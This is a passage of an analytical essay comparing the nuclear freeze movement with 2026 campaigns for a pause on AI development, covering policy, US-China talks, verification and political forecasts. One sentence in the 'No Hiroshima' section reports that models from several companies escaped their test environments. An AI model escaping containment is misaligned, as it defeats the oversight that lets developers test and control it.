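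Trump's announcement does not strictly contradict his opposition to global rules, since two countries can agree on guardrails without accepting regulation by an international body. It does go against what he had said in September. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home from growing technology outages and had replaced the White House cyber director over them. His party had also just lost both chambers of Congress, and a professor in Taipei said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump "desperately needed a win". Any of these could have made an agreement with Xi more attractive, but none shows that he had come to want slower development.

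His other remarks that day suggest he had not. He urged communities to charge for data centres but not to "shut them off", and said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad. Sanders's bill would also make it harder to build abroad, but as part of a halt at home, whereas Trump wanted the data centres built in the United States.

### Has Trump accepted any limits on AI?

| Step in 2026 | Who would have to stop or delay something | What it mainly offers |
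|---|---|---|
| June order | Nobody; a company may give the government 30 days' access | A substitute for compulsory review |
| White House accord | Nobody; signers promise controls and audits | A substitute for regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody | A report on risks and opportunities |
| September agreement with China | Nobody | Talks and a way to handle incidents |
| November chip controls | Chip sellers and their Chinese customers | Restraint of a rival |
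| Shenzhen, as Bessent described it | Both armed forces | A limit on military use |
| "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Further talks |

Of these steps, only the chip controls legally prohibit anything, and they are meant to hold back China. They might slow AI development worldwide a little, but Trump doubted that they would work for long, saying that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". They may also make an agreement harder to reach. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

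None of this tests whether Republicans would accept a limit from Trump that they reject from Democrats. The closest case is the review of models before release, which Trump abolished as Biden's policy and then revived as his own. But Biden's version was compulsory and Trump's is voluntary, so a Republican who preferred Trump's may have done so because its terms were weaker.

The military agreement also has a Democratic precedent. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks. Bessent's version is broader, covering all major military actions. But human control of nuclear weapons never divided the parties the way a pause might, so Trump had little resistance to overcome.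 Most Republicans do oppose limits like Sanders's moratorium, and Trump has offered nothing similar.

If Trump did, his record might help him. Reagan's reputation as a hawk reassured senators that he would not sign a treaty he expected Moscow to break. Trump is known for resisting regulation, so Republicans might believe him if he said a particular limit was necessary. He is less known for distrusting Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he called Xi "my friend" there. His assurance that China would comply would therefore carry less weight, and a sceptical senator might want to hear it from Bessent, who takes a harder line on China.

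Guo Shan, a Chinese research economist, told CNA that the midterms had left Trump less room to deliver what he promised. That seems more likely to be true of tariffs than of limits on AI, which Democrats are more inclined to support. A treaty would still need at least 11 Republican votes if every senator took part. Trump could avoid that vote by making an informal agreement with Xi, but a later president could let it lapse. The Biden administration opened AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not continue under Trump.

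## What the nuclear and AI cases share and where they differ

In December 2026 the push for an AI pause looks most like the Freeze campaign in 1982. As then, many people share the campaigners' worries, a Republican president opposes the proposal, and few voters choose a candidate because of the issue. The table compares the Freeze campaign up to the 1984 election with the AI campaigns up to the start of December 2026.

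| | Nuclear freeze | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One national campaign with roots in the peace movement | Several groups with different demands, and some people inside AI companies |
| Is the demand bilateral? | Yes | Some groups want a treaty; the moratorium bill, the lawsuit and the walkout would bind only the United States |
| President | A Republican opponent who could run again | A Republican opponent who cannot |
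| Rival offer | Reductions before a freeze, START, then SDI | Voluntary testing and audits, talks with China |
| Charge of helping a rival | Reagan said foreign agents had helped create the movement | Critics mostly say that a pause would help China, not that China is behind it |
| Salience | 3% named war as a leading problem in October 1982 | 1% said AI drove their vote in November 2026 |
| Presidential candidates | All but one of the Democrats running in 1984 endorsed a freeze | Most likely Democratic candidates for 2028 want oversight |
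| Support in Congress | A Republican co-author, and 20 senators within weeks | For the moratorium bill, one independent senator and ten House Democrats |

Reagan's opposition did more than anything else to divide Congress over the freeze, so Trump's opposition to a slowdown is the most important similarity. But freeze supporters could get a sympathetic president in 1984 only by defeating Reagan, whereas AI campaigners can try to persuade both parties' candidates in 2028. Republicans controlled the Senate in 1983 and could set the freeze aside, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and can schedule votes that make every member choose a side. Campaigners may welcome such votes, but the freeze first became a visibly Democratic position in the House roll calls.

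The AI campaigns are more fragmented than the Freeze campaign was, although it had its own divisions. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters*, written by someone jailed for protesting at a nuclear weapons laboratory, says the Freeze campaign was wary of direct action. Some of its members eventually founded a separate group, American Peace Test, to practise civil resistance at the Nevada Test Site. PauseAI lost Reichstadter and Kirchner in much the same way. Still, everyone in 1982 could find out what the campaign meant by a freeze, whereas AI groups propose different versions of a pause. Opponents can pick whichever is easiest to attack, usually the one that binds only Americans.

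Reagan's alternatives to a freeze were more ambitious than Trump's alternatives to a pause. START would have cut arsenals that a freeze would have kept at their existing size, and SDI was supposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so Reagan could claim to want more than the movement did. Trump's accord and 30-day reviews would require much less than a pause. Like Broomfield's substitute in 1982, they give Republicans with worried constituents something to support, but those Republicans could hardly present them as the more ambitious policy.

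AI pause campaigners also face an accusation that is easier to answer than the one freeze supporters faced. If a critic says a pause would let China overtake the United States, campaigners can ask for a pause that binds China too. Freeze supporters could not answer the claim about foreign agents by changing the terms of a freeze.

Both salience figures are very low, and the gap between 3 and 1 percent means little because they come from different questions. The share of Americans naming war or international tensions was several times higher by 1985 than in 1982, so AI could matter much more to voters in 2028 than it did in 2026. The candidates' positions could also change quickly. If Ocasio-Cortez ran for president, the field would include a sponsor of the moratorium from the start.

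### The *Foreign Affairs* critique

The heads of AI companies have encouraged the comparison with nuclear weapons. Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, when people ask him how governments could regulate AI. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has proposed an equivalent agency for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

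An essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 argues in detail against using the nuclear precedent as a template for governing AI. The Russian version, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, argues that admirers of the nuclear order give its institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Luck also mattered, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the same essay, emphasises how close the world came to catastrophe during the Cold War, above all in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

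Most of this history is a warning to anyone who wants a non-proliferation treaty for AI chips, but non-proliferation is a poor guide to a freeze. The essay's comparison of the technologies is more relevant. The essay notes that private companies build AI, people use it in almost every industry, its components are harder to track than nuclear materials, and no event like Hiroshima has yet turned fear of it into political action.

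Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more favourable to the analogy, which she thinks can make radical proposals seem legitimate and offer lessons from failed efforts. The freeze is useful in both ways because it made stopping an arms race a mainstream demand but failed to become policy.

### Private companies and civilian uses

The American government paid for every MX missile, so either chamber of Congress could have stopped the programme by refusing to fund it. In July 1983 the House came within seven votes of doing so. But private companies and their investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop it, and Trump could veto that law. An AI pause therefore needs more political support than stopping the MX did, even if the public likes both ideas equally.

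Private ownership also helps campaigners in one respect, because a company can stop without waiting for a law. Anthropic halted its most advanced models around the start of December. The histories of the freeze don't record any missile manufacturer doing something similar. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and company heads who ask for a slower pace, may be more convincing than lifelong protesters. Musk's endorsement of the general idea makes it harder to call a pause left-wing.

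Concern about the concentration of power in AI companies could also appeal to both parties. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the companies' chief executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. A chief executive can decide to release a model that other people later use to do great harm. The article says polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and people who aren't progressives could feel the same way about Sam Altman's power over AI.

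AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. When Congress cut a missile, voters lost nothing they used at home or at work. Under a pause they would keep the models they have, but a hospital or a small business might have to wait longer for a better one. Such delays give a pause more opponents than the freeze had. Those opponents would not all be Republicans, since hospitals, software firms and universities have many Democratic allies. This broader opposition may make a pause less likely to happen, but also less likely to become a purely partisan issue.

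Civilian use of AI complicates some forms of control more than others. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers from Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military applications from civilian ones. A pause would not require that separation, because it would stop anyone from training a more capable model for any purpose. That would make it simpler to define than a ban on military AI, but more expensive for everyone outside the military.

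### No Hiroshima

According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, the AI incidents of 2026 are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure. Models from several companies escaped their test environments, but these events were remote from most people's lives and had not caused large-scale harm. The article also argues that waiting for a disaster would be reckless.

The freeze became a mass movement 35 years after Hiroshima, even though no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A new president and a new generation of missiles were enough to set it off. But people in 1982 already knew what a nuclear bomb could do to a city. People who worry about superintelligence have to describe something that has never existed, and many of their listeners will reasonably ask for evidence.

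A disaster might not produce restraint. After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy and then built tens of thousands of warheads. An AI catastrophe could similarly persuade each government that it needed better AI than its rival.

### Would a pause be as stable as a freeze?

A nuclear freeze would have left the United States and the Soviet Union able to destroy each other. If the Soviet Union had secretly added 50 warheads to its 7,500, its arsenal would have grown by less than 1 percent, and it would still have faced retaliation. A country that cheated on an AI pause might gain much more, if a short lead in AI could become a lasting one.

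Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, explains the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He notes that cooperation can become stable if they play repeatedly. A simple version shows why. Suppose that in each round a country gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 5 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Each holds back until it catches the other cheating, and then races for good. If p is the chance that there will be another round, and a cheat goes unnoticed for k rounds, holding back is the better choice when

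3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 × (1 − p^k) / (1 − p) + p^k / (1 − p)

which simplifies to p^k ≥ 1/2.

| Rounds of racing before the rival notices | Chance of another round needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 50% |
| 2 | At least 71% |
| 3 | At least 79% |

The points are invented, but in general restraint becomes harder to sustain when detection is slow or when one side can win the whole contest in a round or two. Deterrence prolonged the nuclear contest because neither side could destroy the other without being destroyed itself. Kluth doubts that AI offers the same stability and quotes Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this will expect few further rounds and see little reason to hold back.

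The answer changes if the main danger is losing control of AI, because a country that races alone could then be harmed by its own system and miss out on the 5 points. If racing alone is worth only 2 points, each country is better off holding back for as long as the other does, even if it could cheat without being noticed. Whether they hold back therefore depends largely on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing see superintelligence mainly as a weapon or as something they could lose control of, and so far Trump has mostly talked about it as a prize.

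Deterrence could also be a reason to pause AI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence could break nuclear deterrence, under which an attacker can expect a devastating reply. If it could, a pause would help preserve deterrence, as a freeze would have.

### How each side could check a limit on AI

Warheads and missiles are physical objects, while anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. This makes a ban on possessing dangerous models very hard to enforce. But a pause would restrict the training of new models, and developers still need large numbers of chips, buildings and power lines for that. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how the United States and China might monitor it:

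1. They agree on an amount of computing and on which chips count. Anyone planning a training run above that amount has to declare it in advance.
2. National law requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they cannot alter undetected. The chips themselves might use cryptography to confirm how a company had used them without revealing its methods.
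3. A joint body compares these records with inventories of chips and asks for access to a site when they don't match.

Daley's agreement would only give each side warning of the other's training runs, which he considers weaker than a limit on capabilities but still useful. The two governments could in principle use the same system to enforce a pause if they banned large runs instead of asking companies to declare them. Scoville's argument about the freeze would then apply, since any run above the permitted size would be a violation.

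An AI pause would be harder to verify than a freeze on missile tests. A busy missile factory would have looked suspicious under a nuclear freeze, but a busy data centre under an AI pause could be serving customers with chips that can also train a model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Any limit on training compute would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model every year, after three years a developer could stay within the original limit and train a model that would once have needed eight times as much.

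Daley worries most that solving one of these problems can make another worse. More detailed records give more assurance but may reveal commercial or military secrets. If the two sides hide those details, more uncertainty remains. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating, but they would also let each side infer more about the other's work. Politicians who oppose the agreement could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections.

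Daley illustrates this with the test-ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it could accept, not on a scientific calculation. They eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors. The later history is more encouraging. In 1987 the two countries agreed to as many as 20 short-notice inspections a year for the INF Treaty, mainly because Gorbachev was willing to admit inspectors. AI campaigners could fairly conclude that verification depends on political will as well as technology. But Gorbachev was opening sites to confirm the removal of missiles he had already decided to give up, while an AI company would be exposing its most valuable current work.

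The country in the lead has another reason to refuse a halt. Daley thinks even limited monitoring is plausible only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. Reagan opposed a freeze because he thought the United States was behind, and Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it is ahead. Politicians can object to a halt from either position, so the argument probably won't go away if China catches up.

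Some writers oppose an agreement even if it could be verified reasonably well. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the fact that AI could greatly increase a state's power. This is equally a reason for the United States to want that power and to want a limit on China's. Which reason is stronger depends on how confident one is that the United States would win the race and could control what it built.

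### Three forecasts

People who cite the nuclear freeze as a precedent for an AI pause usually have one of three outcomes in mind. A pause could become a Democratic cause, stay cross-party, or become a Democratic cause while a Republican president negotiates his own limit on AI. These forecasts need definite tests, because otherwise anyone could claim to have been right by pointing to a few sympathetic Republicans or hostile Democrats.

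| Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Democratic cause | The party's 2028 platform does not ask for a pause, or Republicans support one in a roll call almost as often as Democrats do |
| Cross-party cause | Most Democrats vote for a pause and most Republicans vote against it |
| Democratic cause, Republican limit | The Democrats never adopt a pause, or Trump leaves office in January 2029 without having accepted a binding limit on AI development |

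The House votes of 1982 and 1983 are the best evidence for the first forecast, since they show how quickly the parties in Congress can divide once a president opposes a measure. All the House sponsors of the moratorium bill are Democrats, which also supports the forecast. The Democrats' caution is evidence against it. In 1984 nearly every Democratic candidate endorsed a freeze, while in 2026 party advisers were telling candidates in close races to avoid AI regulation altogether. Republican hostility won't make a pause a Democratic cause unless Democrats also want one, and it is quite possible that neither party will.

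The 1970 Senate resolution supports the cross-party forecast, because two Republicans wrote it and the Democratic leadership backed it. But no president was campaigning against that resolution, whereas Trump is campaigning against an AI slowdown. There is some conservative interest in nuclear-style controls on AI. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026) recommended them in Townhall, a conservative site, on the day Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But a columnist risks much less by taking that view than a Republican senator would.

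Voters of the two parties could stay closer together than their politicians. Most evangelicals still favoured a freeze in 1983, when most House Republicans were probably against it, and majorities of both parties' voters said in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. Opinion polls may therefore show less partisanship than votes in Congress. The votes in Congress are the better test, because politicians have to pass a pause or ratify a treaty.

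The INF Treaty is the obvious precedent for the third forecast. Trump has also revived the review of new models that he abolished when it was Biden's policy, so he is evidently willing to adopt a weaker form of a Democratic idea. Some people with hawkish reputations have already argued for AI arms control. Henry Kissinger, who attacked the INF Treaty in 1987, later co-wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control*. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), by the conservative historian Niall Ferguson, calls for Cold War-style arms control and describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China.

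Reagan's first-term record counts against expecting the same from Trump. Reagan wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, yet he signed no nuclear arms treaty until Gorbachev changed the Soviet position. Trump has shown no comparable wish to limit AI. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, but he has not offered to give up anything China has or is building. An agreement between Trump and Xi about military decisions would not confirm the forecast, since both countries could go on developing more capable models.

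The third forecast can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the pause to become a Democratic cause, as the first does, and also a Republican president to accept a limit. People who know how the 1980s ended find the third tempting, perhaps because it makes a better story.

The freeze alone is not enough to estimate how likely it is that a pause on AI will become a Democratic cause. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record. If we count only the freeze, which became a Democratic cause, the rule gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67 percent, that the next case of restraint will too. If we add the 1970 resolution and SALT I, which both had bipartisan support, the probability falls to (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on which cases we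 count, and the rule does not account for any of the differences between missiles and AI. The precedent is much more useful for deciding what to watch than for estimating a probability.

### Advice for campaigners

The best-supported advice is to ask for something simple and bilateral. *Framing Matters* attributes the freeze's appeal to its fairness as well as its simplicity, because people who distrusted the Soviet Union knew the deal would end if either side broke it. The ballots and polls support this, with some exceptions. For example, Montana's measure won 57 percent even though it opposed basing the MX in the state whatever Moscow did. For AI, bilateral wording also addresses the question that split Americans in 2026, whether to slow down if other countries might get ahead.

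But a simple demand can win over voters without binding the politicians who adopt it. Jackson and Warner also called their proposal a freeze, and in 1983 the House passed a freeze that allowed new missiles. Campaigners for an AI pause would have the same trouble if a senator offered a "pause" that began after the next two generations of models. They need a slogan for the public and a more exact text for Congress. Forsberg's proposed condition on spending is a good model for that text. An AI version would have the president offer China a verified pause. American companies would have to stop if China accepted and could continue if it refused.

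LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Their advice can be reconciled with Forsberg's. American inspectors can't verify anything in China until the two governments agree, but Congress could already require American laboratories to keep the records that Daley's scheme depends on. That requirement would give the United States something to offer in negotiations without making its companies stop first.

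Recruiting Republicans early is sensible, although the freeze doesn't show that it prevents a partisan split. Hatfield backed the freeze from the beginning, and seven Republicans on the House committee defied Reagan in June 1982, yet the parties still divided. One reason to recruit Republicans in 2026 is that a bill would need at least four of them in the Senate and a treaty at least 11. Early supporters can also help long afterward, as Hatfield did ten years later when he co-sponsored the moratorium that ended American nuclear tests.

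Which Republicans campaigners recruit also matters. Hatfield was a well-known dove, so colleagues learned little from his support. The experiments on hawks and doves suggest that a senator known for distrusting China would reassure more people, provided he would say that a particular agreement could be verified. Campaigners might do better with one such senator than with several who already dislike the technology companies.

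Delaying endorsements has the weakest support in the history. Kehler regretted how the campaign had dealt with politicians, but the House had split before the Democrats chose a nominee, and nothing the campaign did in 1984 could have undone Reagan's opposition. Campaigners can't stop a candidate from endorsing them, but they can decide what to ask for in return. The 1984 endorsements tied the movement to the Democrats but produced very little policy. In 2027, it would be better to ask every candidate in both parties for the same specific vote than to ask them all to delay their endorsements.
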